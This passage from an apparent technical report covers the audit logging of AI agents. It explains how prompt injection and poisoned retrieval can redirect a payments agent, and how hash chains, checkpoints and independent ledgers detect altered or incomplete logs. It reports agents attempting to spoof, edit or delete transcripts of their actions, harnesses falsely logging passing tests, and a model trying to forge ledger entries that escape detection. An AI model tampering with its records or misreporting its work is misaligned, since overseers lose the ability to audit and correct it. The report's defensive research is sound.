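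The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and on 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). They now cover memory operations as well. Field names may change, so a company that wants to compare records over several years should note which version of the conventions its software follows.

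### A correct guess and a supported finding

A log can contain all the right texts but lack the connections between them. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied one such connection in logs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank for testing agents against planted instructions. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, the agents had to explain the action and cite the inputs it was based on, using short labels such as "in-3".

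In one case, the agent reads a bill and then pays the recipient named in it, citing "in-3" as its basis. The log contains the bill and the payment, but connecting "in-3" to the bill requires a table that matches labels to documents, and the log may not include that table.

Yun and colleagues asked three questions about each payment or other action:

1. Does the value under investigation, such as the account number, appear in the user's own request?
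2. Which earlier outside records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

The answers to the last two have exact definitions. Let *s* be the value and *a* the action. E(*a*) is the set of outside records available before the action, and ℓ(*e*) is the address of record *e* in the log. B(*a*) is the set of labels that the agent cited, and *m* is the table that translates a label into an address. Then:

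H(*s*, *a*) = { ℓ(*e*) : *e* is in E(*a*) and *s* occurs in *e* }

J(*s*, *a*) = H(*s*, *a*) ∩ { *m*(*b*) : *b* is in B(*a*) }

H is the set of earlier records that contain the value, and a text search can find them. J is the set of records in H that the agent also cited. Computing J requires *m*, unless the agent cited nothing or no earlier record contains the value. In both cases J is empty, whatever the table contains.

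The test set had 64 cases from 13 banking tasks. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, read each case with and without the table. In 28 cases, the table was needed to identify the record the agent had cited, so the only justified answer without it was that the evidence was insufficient.

| Reader | Table supplied? | Supported findings | Justified "cannot tell" | Unsupported claims | Unsupported but right |
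|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet named a source in 26 of the 28 cases and was right in 22 of them, which an ordinary accuracy test would have counted as correct. In the case of the bill, Sonnet gave the same correct answer with and without the table, but without it Sonnet was guessing, and the guess happened to match the full record, which it could not see. When Sonnet had the table, anyone could check its answer against the evidence.

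This difference matters because an investigator with only the reduced log could not have told the four wrong answers from the 22 right ones. A second opinion from another model would not have solved the problem, since in 11 cases both readers made the same correct but unsupported claim. If the payments company relied on such an answer to try to recover its money from a software vendor, the vendor could fairly ask what connected the label to the page.

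Zhu and Pu found a similar tendency to guess when they gave models logs that fitted two origins equally well. Asking for sufficient evidence in the prompt reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three models, but the other two still named an origin every time.

Yun and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless strings to test whether the readers were guessing from the spelling. Luna's unsupported claims fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still made 26. A simple program that searched for matching text and looked up labels in the table was right in all 64 cases, including those where the evidence was insufficient. A company should use such a program rather than a language model for this kind of lookup.

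In another experiment on the same cases, Yun and colleagues added the agent's own explanation and citations to the tool log, but readers did not get better at finding where the value had appeared earlier. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63. These differences are too small to show that explanations do harm. Yun and colleagues recommend keeping the explanations, clearly marked as generated text, along with the tool calls and results, their order, the user's original request and the table of labels.

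### Limits of the AgentDojo study

All 64 cases come from one simulated bank, and Yun and colleagues removed the table themselves, so the study does not show how often real logs lack one. It also did not test human investigators. Each reader answered only once per condition, although hosted models can respond differently to the same input. Yun and colleagues chose Sonnet only after seeing Luna's results. Even with the table, both readers made mistakes, including some in the 36 cases that did not require it.

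The study also cannot show how well guessing would work against an attacker trying to mislead the investigator. Yun and colleagues prepared an attack to shift the blame to a harmless document, but none of their 214 completed runs with it delivered the planted text.

A citation shows which text the agent named, which may not be the text that caused the action. In a separate trial with published attack texts, four of 54 attacked runs led to a qualifying incident. In all four, the agent did not cite the planted text for the first harmful action, although in two it had cited that text earlier in the run. An investigator who relied on the citations for that action would have missed the attack each time.

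Yun and colleagues tried to test causation by removing a suspected text and running the agent again, but only one case qualified. The harmful action did not recur in the two runs without the text or in the two unchanged runs, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of removing the text. Investigators can learn from a removal only if they can first reproduce the incident, which is a good reason to record the exact context and settings.

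### How much storage the texts need

Suppose an agent makes 40 model calls in one run, and each call includes 50 passages of 300 tokens. At about four bytes per token, the passages take up:

40 × 50 × 300 × 4 bytes = 2,400,000 bytes, or 2.4 MB

Much of this is repetition, because successive calls often include the same passages. A company can instead store each distinct passage once and list only hashes for each call. A common type of hash, SHA-256, is 32 bytes long, so the lists need:

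40 × 50 × 32 bytes = 64,000 bytes, or 64 KB

Each distinct passage adds 1,200 bytes. If the run uses 200 different passages, they take up 240 KB, and the total of 304 KB is about an eighth of the original 2.4 MB. If all 40 calls use the same 50 passages, the total falls to 124 KB. If every call retrieves new passages, the method saves no space within that run, though it still helps when other runs retrieve the same passages.

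These figures leave out the rest of the context, such as earlier tool results, but a company can store the repeated parts the same way. The harness must also compute each hash from the passage as the model received it. If it hashes the full passage and then cuts off the last paragraph, the log will point to a version that includes a paragraph the model never received.

Even without this saving, a company with 1,000 such runs a day would produce 2.4 GB of passages daily, or about 440 GB in six months, the AI Act's minimum retention period for the logs of high-risk systems. That fits on one ordinary disk. Searchable logging services cost more per gigabyte, but the company can keep the passages in cheaper storage.

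Keeping the hashes and deleting the passages would save even more space, but investigators could not recover the deleted text from a hash alone. If the attacker restored the supplier page and no backup held the altered version, they could use the hash to show only that the agent had read something different from the current page, and only if the log was accurate.

### Why a company might not keep everything

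The strongest reason to keep every retrieved text is that nobody knows in advance which one will matter. Nobody had reason to single out the altered supplier page from the 49 other passages until the packaging firm asked for its money. A replay also needs the complete context, because leaving out passages that seem irrelevant could change what the model does.

The same log can harm people who have nothing to do with the incident. Kaptein and colleagues, who all work for a company that makes monitoring software for agents, concede that an audit trail "contains the sensitive data it aims to protect". An intruder who could not open the original personnel files or contracts might find extracts from them in the agent's log. The log also preserves any planted instructions, so the same attack could work on a language model that helps to analyse the log.

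In the EU, such a log usually falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Nannini and colleagues list invoice-processing agents among those the GDPR affects, because invoices contain data about employees and vendors. The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. A company has a weak justification for storing 50 passages from every run if it only thinks they might be useful one day. Explaining wrong payments is a more specific purpose, and it supports keeping the passages for as long as such errors typically take to surface.

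People can also ask a company to erase their data. Suppose a former supplier, a sole trader, asks the payments company to delete her bank details. Removing her page from the knowledge base would not be enough if the logs of 300 runs contained copies of it. If the company instead stores each passage once and records only its hash in the logs, it can delete that one copy and leave the hashes in place.

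A hash can still be personal data. Anyone who has the hash of a bare account number can hash possible account numbers until one matches. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The provider of a high-risk agent could invoke the AI Act's retention period, but Article 12 does not name retrieved texts, so it is unclear how far this exception would cover them. The payments company has no logging duty under the Act, so it would need another reason to keep the data, such as a dispute with its bank over the lost money.

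Contracts can also restrict logging. Some model providers offer zero-retention agreements. Under these, apart from agreed exceptions, the provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after returning the answer. This protects the customer's data, but nobody can later get the context from the provider. The payments company can still log the context in its own harness, unless its contracts with its own customers forbid that. If it doesn't, there may be no copy of the context.

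### Redaction, tiers and holds

Redaction means removing sensitive details before they enter the log. A simple filter would replace every bank account number with "[ACCOUNT]", which would destroy the most important clue in the payments example. A better filter would use a keyed hash to replace each number with its own code, which stays the same wherever the number appears. The log might then show that the agent paid account A7, that A7 appeared only in the supplier page, and that four other passages contained account K2. The investigator could identify the suspicious page without seeing any account number.

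Redaction makes replay less reliable, because a model may treat a placeholder such as "A7" differently from a real account number. The company could keep the original values in a separate, locked store and restore them for an investigation, but that store would need the same protection as an unredacted log.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest splitting the record into two tiers. The company would always keep the metadata and make it widely available to auditors, while the contents of each step would be under stricter controls and available only for investigating incidents. In the payments example, the metadata could include the identifiers, ranks, keyed hashes, tool names and times. The contents would be the passages, the full context and the tool's arguments. OpenTelemetry's option of storing content outside the trace suits this arrangement.

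Kaptein and colleagues do not suggest how long to keep each tier. The sensible minimum for the contents depends on how quickly people notice a wrong action. A supplier that doesn't get paid will probably complain within weeks. An agent with lasting memory, whose false notes can cause harm months later, needs either longer retention or a permanent copy of the source text behind each note. The permanent copy usually means keeping less, since it covers a few texts instead of every run.

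An incident hold suspends deletion when someone suspects something has gone wrong. It lets a company set short retention periods for ordinary runs and still preserve the evidence it needs. The hold has to extend beyond the run that caused the complaint. The company can search the metadata for the altered page's identifier and version, find every other run that retrieved it, and protect those records too. The hold should also cover any earlier run that wrote a note the agent later used. When the investigation and any legal claims are over, the company can resume normal deletion.

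A hold cannot restore texts that have expired. If the payments company kept contents for 30 days, it would delete the 10 March passages on 9 April, one day before the second payment. A hold placed after that payment would save the April context, including the note with the wrong account number. The March metadata would still identify revision 7 of the supplier page, but the investigator could read that revision only if the page's editing history or a backup had kept it.

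## How can anyone know that the record is complete and unaltered?

Even if a company's log contains every field an investigator needs, somebody may have changed it. An attacker may want to delete the altered supplier page from the log, and a vendor that hosts the payments agent may want to hide a fault in its harness. The systems under investigation may also interfere with the log. Brömme (2026) reports in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts of what the agents had done.

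A trustworthy log needs integrity and completeness. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them, and completeness means that the harness wrote an entry for every relevant event. Cryptography can largely secure integrity, but checking completeness requires a record kept by someone else.

### A hash chain with four entries

A hash chain links each log entry to all the entries before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from outside the machine they run on, uses a typical version. Each row stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which the software computes from the previous hash, the sequence number and the new content:

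*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. SHA-256 is hard to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy function and leaves out the sequence number. The toy function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last four digits. The chain starts from zero.

| Entry | Number in the entry | Original hash | Hash after a full rewrite |
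|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness retrieves a supplier page | 118, the page number | 0118 | 0118 |
| 2. The model proposes a payment | 4471, the end of the account number | 8129 | 5866 |
| 3. The bank confirms the payment | 1403, the time | 3402 | 3249 |
| 4. The agent saves the account in memory | 4471 | 9933 | 2927 |

The original hash of entry 2, for example, is 31 × 118 + 4471 = 8129.

Suppose the vendor wants the log to show that the agent chose the packaging firm's real account, which ends in 2208. It changes only the number in entry 2. An investigator who recomputes the hash gets 31 × 118 + 2208 = 5866, but the log still contains 8129, so the edit is obvious. If the vendor also replaces that hash, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the investigator now gets 3249 instead of 3402.

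The vendor could instead delete entry 4 to hide that the agent saved the wrong account. The other three entries still match their hashes, so the log passes the check. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) point out in *BioFirewall* that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The check therefore can't distinguish a log with its ending cut off from one that was always shorter.

A full rewrite of the record also passes the check. The vendor changes the account to 2208 in entries 2 and 4, then recomputes every hash from entry 2 onwards. The last column of the table shows the result. An investigator who receives only this version will find no fault in it.

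SHA-256 would not prevent either trick. It makes it impractical to find a different entry with the same hash, but the vendor doesn't need to if it can replace the hashes too.

### Signatures, checkpoints and timestamps

A digital signature lets others verify that the holder of a secret key approved a particular text. If the harness signs each hash, an outsider who breaks into the log storage cannot rewrite the chain without the key, but the vendor can, because its harness holds the key.

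A checkpoint deals with this by giving the latest hash and the number of entries to someone else. If an auditor had received "4 entries, 9933" on 10 March, the shortened log would have too few entries and the rewritten one would end in 2927 instead of 9933.

Checkpoints protect only the entries that came before them. *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising and auditing agents' tool calls, demonstrates this with a log of 600 entries and outside checkpoints at entries 200 and 400. When the testers cut the log to 350 entries, the checkpoint at 400 exposed the deletion. When they cut it to 550, both the chain and the checkpoint still passed, so the deletion of the last 50 entries went undetected.

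The interval between checkpoints therefore matters. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk settings. For the payments agent, that would mean a checkpoint after every payment, but the agent saves its note after the payment, so the note would remain unprotected until the next checkpoint. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) instead sets a checkpoint at each pass through the agent's loop, which limits the exposed part of the record to one pass.

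A public timestamp adds a reliable date. *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001) describes an internet standard in which a trusted third party certifies that data existed before a particular time. The company can send the third party the final hash without revealing the log. If the vendor rewrote the chain in April, it could get an April timestamp for the new version but not one from 10 March.

A dishonest vendor could still prepare two versions of the record on 10 March, have both timestamped, and later produce whichever suited it. This is called a fork. To detect it, an investigator needs to know which version the vendor committed to first. One way to establish this is to require the vendor to publish its checkpoints in one agreed place.

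In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured these differences by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the last event each time because no later entry depended on it. It detected none of the forks. Their full system, which adds published checkpoints, detected all the edits, deletions and forks.

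A company can keep its log verifiable without storing personal data forever. In *aiAuthZ*, the row hashes cover digests of the contents rather than the contents, so the company can erase old contents and record the erasure as a new entry, and the chain still verifies.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a public ledger maintained by many computers, so no single company can quietly rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on one. Their software collects 100 events and combines their hashes in pairs, repeating this until a single hash remains, which forms a structure called a Merkle tree. The software then hashes the result together with the previous batch's value and publishes the 32-byte outcome. To prove later that one event was in the batch, the company has to reveal that event's record and about seven hashes, but not the other 99 events.

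The main advantage of publishing checkpoints on a public blockchain is that the parties to a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a timestamp authority could be cheaper and simpler if the payments company and its vendor had named one in their contract. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

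The published hash proves that a record existed by a certain time and that a copy shown later is the same record, but not that the record was true. Brömme warns that a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and publish the hash of a harmless substitute. The order of entries on a blockchain can also reflect fees and network delays instead of the order in which the agents acted. Since the blockchain holds only hashes, the company still has to store the log and give it to investigators.

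Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action never reaches their recorder, the blockchain will still contain a valid commitment to a log that omits it.

### Two histories with the same log

The IETF's AIMS draft requires tamper-evident records, but Zhao argues that tamper evidence cannot show whether a log is complete. Financial auditors already separate the two questions, checking both whether the transactions in a company's books happened and whether the books contain every transaction. For the second check, they start from outside sources, such as confirmations from other firms, and look for matching entries in the books.

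Zhao applies this to claims about agents. A claim can be audited only if the parties fix four things in advance:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and period covered;
- the records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test, but "Every payment in March went to an account that a person had approved" could pass once somebody specifies which records to check and what rule to apply. The result is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

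Zhao then uses the same model as the earlier proof about missing account numbers. It assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit actions from its log but never invents any, and that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, keep accurate records that the audited party cannot change. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records. A rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

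Now suppose the policy requires an approval for every email, and consider two worlds:

1. The agent sends two emails, both approved, and logs both.
2. The agent sends the same two emails and a third without approval, and logs only the first two.

The claim that every email had an approval is true only in the first world, but the agent's log is identical in both. As with the missing account numbers, a rule based only on this log cannot distinguish the two worlds, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". This is Zhao's lemma, and it holds for any two worlds that have the same records but differ in whether the claim is true.

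Signing the log doesn't reveal that an email is missing, because leaving it out alters no signed entry. An outside checkpoint of the log doesn't help either, since it would be the same if the agent had never retrieved the email.

The claim that an agent sent no unapproved emails is easier to disprove than to support. One email is enough to contradict it, if the records show that the agent sent the email and a complete, independent list of approvals doesn't include it. To support the claim, an auditor has to rule out every possible unapproved email, which requires evidence that would have revealed one, such as the log of a gateway through which all outgoing mail must pass.

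The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous, because a faulty or dishonest harness can log actions that never happened. An auditor who doubts this assumption should check the agent's log against the gateway's log even to confirm that an email went out.

### The March emails

Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. The narrower, auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy. That policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the email is sent. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep a record.

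| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's configuration only | Claim undecidable | It shows that the agent may email any address, not what it sent |
| All three records match for one email | This email complied | The server logged the approval four seconds before delivery |
| The agent's log has a click on "confirm", the gateway has the delivery, and the server's complete log has no approval | Claim contradicted | The click is not an approval under the policy |
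| The agent's log names no approval for an email, and the server has lost its log for that hour | This email undecidable | An approval may have existed |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | Fourth email undecidable | A person may have sent it from the same account |

In the fourth row, the approval is missing because a storage migration failed, so an auditor who treated the gap as a violation would be wrongly blaming the agent. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate fault.

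In the last row, the gateway recorded a fourth email that isn't in the agent's log, which the auditor could not have discovered from the log's valid signature. But the gateway recorded only which account sent the email, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it and left it out of its log. The firm could have resolved this by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

### False records with valid seals

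Zhao's emails are a teaching example, but Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem on working software in *Hearsay*. They first examined 16 agent frameworks, most of them for programming, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing like it, and the other three kept only a running log that the framework itself wrote. One of these logs had a checksum, but the framework computed that too.

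A language model performed this audit and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that passed. The sample includes only frameworks with public source code, which excludes products such as Claude Code, so the result may not apply to every commercial harness.

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent, and made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never produced, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody changed the records after aider wrote them.

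A harness can also leave things out of the record without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues found that 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls and 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. They could not explain the other two.

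SWE-agent never executed the rejected calls, so the log omitted no actions, but the calls could still matter to an investigator. Suppose the payments agent first proposed one payment to the real account and another to the thief's, and the harness rejected both and asked for a single call. If the agent then chose the thief's account, the final log would contain only that payment, with no sign that the model had also proposed paying the real account.

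Such gaps were uncommon overall. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

### Whether readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether careful reading can reveal a false record. They took 115 records from programming tasks and made a copy of each with one message removed, rewritten or invented. They refined their method until a language model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. Three models and a human panel then judged the records one at a time.

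| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Unaltered records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Humans, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive than it looks, because it also suspected two in five of the genuine records.

All three models and the human panel noticed invented content more often than missing content. Dai and colleagues also asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts of the runs. Claude judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek judged faithful records unfaithful more often (11 of 14) than incomplete ones (8 of 14). Both did better on the invented paragraph, which Claude caught in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. The paragraph mentioned tests whose output was not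 in the record, a discrepancy the models could notice. But when Dai and colleagues asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

Newer models may well notice more inconsistencies, but Zhao's lemma still applies to them. If an honest run could have produced the shortened record, nothing in the record shows that it was shortened.

The records were still useful for ordinary diagnosis. With them, the three models correctly named the fault behind a programming task in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% from the final code alone. But the models overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A confident and correct report from a model is therefore not evidence that the underlying log is sound.

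### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy was to keep a second record of the same events outside the harness. They collected this record at two points that no harness can avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and a program on the agent's machine logged each process that started and each file that changed. Both wrote to a hash-chained ledger, and a public service timestamped the ledger's latest entry.

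A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. It treated entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the record as inventions or rewrites. It took both directions to expose all 28 false aider records.

The main test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses. Dai and colleagues fixed all the comparison rules before the runs began, and the program read each record on its own, as an auditor would. It found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, since the missing tool calls it reported in 15 of them were genuine omissions by SWE-agent. When Dai and colleagues later added two harnesses under the same rules, the program found 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms.

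An earlier test shows why fixing the rules first mattered. The program found 109 changes in 115 altered records, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had defined in advance, such as for text that a harness legitimately adds. That number fell to one only after they had seen the records and added more exceptions.

They also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert false entries that would escape detection. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record, because the program checked only whether the sentence had ever occurred. A stricter version, which counted each genuine sentence only once, stopped every attempt in a second round of 50 but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

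Giving the ledger to a human or model investigator does not replace this comparison. The three models identified the fault about as often with the ledger as without it, or slightly less often.

### What a second writer can miss

An action that avoids both the harness's log and the second writer leaves no trace in either. In the main test, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no run made an outside connection. A company's agent usually has more exits, such as a browser, an email account and several cloud services. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make a bypass harder, but someone with a stolen hardware key could still get around the protection.

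The proxy also can't check a tool result that the harness never sends back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the main test was to such a result, in the last message of the run. The original output showed a failed test, but the harness's record showed a pass. If a payment were the last step of a run, a harness could falsify the bank's confirmation in the same way, though the bank's own records would reveal it.

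A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failed test results into passes before the model saw them, so the copy of the model's traffic also contained the false results. The process log held the test program's own exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. The process log raised no alarm in 14 runs without falsified results.

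The same problem could mislead someone investigating a planted text. Suppose a compromised harness retrieves an accurate supplier page and changes the account number before passing it to the model. The proxy's ledger would correctly show that the model received the wrong number, but the investigator might conclude that somebody had altered the page. To find out where the number changed, the company also needs the knowledge base's own record of what it returned.

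### Cost, privacy and control

The computing overhead was small in these tests. The proxy added about one millisecond to a typical model call. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times the storage of the harness's records, but actually used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. The core of the system was about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. Someone has to update those extra lines when a harness changes its format, which may become the larger burden. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so these figures may not hold for agents that run for days.

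The privacy risk is greater, because a complete copy of the model's traffic is a second log containing the same contracts and bank details. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers. If a supplier asks the company to erase her data, the company must deal with both copies.

Zhao advises limiting the second record to the fields that the decision rule needs. For a claim about approved payments, the account number, the amount and a few identifiers may be enough. For tracing a payment to a document, the second writer could store a keyed hash of each passage. An investigator could then confirm that the harness's copy was genuine or notice that a passage was missing, but could not recover the missing text. A company that distrusts its harness enough to worry about lost passages has to store the full text of each passage in the second record.

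The second writer is independent only if the party that controls it is independent. Dai and colleagues' ledger ran in a database whose owner could switch off its protections. If the payments company owned both the harness and the ledger, it could rewrite the records in both, at least back to the last outside timestamp. Comparing the two records would still catch accidental errors, but it would not convince a hostile bank or court.

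The model's provider may hold a copy that the company can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the main test, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider would usually have no copies. The provider may also have an interest in the outcome if the dispute is over whether its model ignored the correct account number.

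Zhao recommends that official guidance ask each organisation to name a second party to record every class of consequential action, and to compare the two records routinely. For the payments agent, the bank already records the transfers. The host of the knowledge base could record retrievals, and a proxy run by an outside firm could record the model's context. If the company compared the records every week, it would find a missing entry while the other party still had its copy.

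## Which text in the model's context produced the output?

Suppose the payments company's log is complete and an independent copy confirms it. The investigator has the exact context, including the 50 passages, but still has to show which of them led the agent to pay the account ending in 4471. Searching for that number is a sensible first step, but it may not be enough, because several passages may contain the number and a planted instruction can change a payment without containing any number.

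Attribution methods give each text a score for its influence on the output. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists three that work on the context: ContextCite, TracLLM and AttnTrace. ContextCite and TracLLM leave texts out and measure how the model's output changes, while AttnTrace uses values from inside the model.

### What a score measures

Let *N* be the set of texts *T*₁ to *T*ₙ in the context, and let *O* be the logged output. For any subset *S* of *N*, *v*(*S*) is the probability that the model produces *O* given only its usual instructions and the texts in *S*. A method uses values of *v* to score each text and returns the *K* texts with the highest scores, where *K* is often five.

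To find how likely the model is to produce *O* from a given context, investigators give it the context followed by *O* and multiply the probabilities it assigns to each token of *O*. This takes one model call per selection of texts, without rerunning the model until it happens to produce *O*.

*O* can also be part of an output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets the user select any phrase and computes its probability given the context and everything the model wrote before that phrase. For the payment, the investigator would select the account number, since the amount probably came from the invoice. If the agent wrote out its reasoning first and mentioned 4471 there, the model could copy the number from that reasoning, so removing the altered page would barely change the number's probability in the tool call. The investigator should therefore score the first place where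 the number appears.

The simplest score is the single-text contribution, which gives the model one text at a time:

*s*ᵢ = *v*({*T*ᵢ})

Leave-one-out does the opposite. It removes one text from the full context and measures how far the probability falls:

*s*ᵢ = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *T*ᵢ)

A passage with the packaging firm's real account number would probably get a negative leave-one-out score, because removing the passage should make the wrong number more likely.

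The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Here it averages what a text adds to every possible selection of the other texts:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *T*ᵢ) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over all selections *S* that don't contain *T*ᵢ, and |*S*| is the number of texts in *S*. Equivalently, if we add the texts to the context one at a time, the Shapley value is how much adding *T*ᵢ raises the probability, averaged over all possible orders.

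With 50 passages, single-text scoring takes 50 model calls and leave-one-out takes 51. An exact Shapley value would need a call for each of the 2⁵⁰ possible selections of passages, more than a thousand trillion. Researchers instead sample some of the orders in which the passages can be added, and 20 orders of 50 passages take about 1,000 calls.

### Two copies of the same page

Suppose the attacker planted the altered page twice, and either copy alone makes the model output the wrong account number with probability 0.9. The probability is still 0.9 with both copies and 0 with neither.

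Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the other copy is still in the context. The Shapley value averages what a copy adds over all orders in which the texts could be added. In half of these orders, the copy comes before the other copy and raises the probability from 0 to 0.9. In the other half, it comes second and adds nothing. Each copy therefore gets (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45.

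Single-text scoring gets this case right but fails when two texts produce the output only in combination. For example, one might be an instruction to use the bank details in the latest supplier notice, and the other might be a false notice containing the thief's account.

| Score of each text | Either text is enough | Both texts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-text contribution | 0.9 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.9 |
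| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Only the Shapley value detects the two texts both when the wrong payments require them together and when either is enough. It doesn't distinguish these cases, though, and the repair depends on which one applies, because deleting one text stops the payments only if both are needed.

Attackers have reason to plant several copies because retrieval may miss some of them. *PoisonedRAG* planted five texts for each question. If all five are equally effective, each gets a Shapley value of 0.9 / 5 = 0.18 but a leave-one-out score of 0, so an investigator who used only leave-one-out would wrongly rule out all five.

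### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues approximate the model's behaviour with a simple equation. Their program creates random versions of the context, keeping or dropping each text with equal probability, and computes the probability of the original output for each version. It then fits this equation to the results:

log( *v* / (1 − *v*) ) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the version contains text *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*ᵢ is the text's score, and *b* is a constant. The left-hand side, called the logit, converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, which suits a linear equation better.

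The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This fits the observation that a statement usually depends on only a few texts. It also lets the program use fewer versions than there are texts (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025). In one example by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica, and two of those sentences were mainly responsible for the answer.

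Several copies of a planted text are a problem here too. If there are five, on average only one random version in 32 lacks all of them. The TracLLM paper gives the program's default as 64 versions, so about two would show what the model does without the planted text. Fitting the equation to plain probabilities, without the penalty, would give each copy a weight of only 0.9 / 2⁴, or about 0.06, which random variation can easily hide.

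### TracLLM

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduce the cost of Shapley values by scoring groups of texts first. With 50 passages and *K* = 5, the search works like this:

1. Split the passages into eight groups of six or seven.
2. Score each group as if it were a single text, and keep the best five.
3. Halve each remaining group, score the halves, and again keep the best five.
4. Repeat until every remaining group is a single passage.

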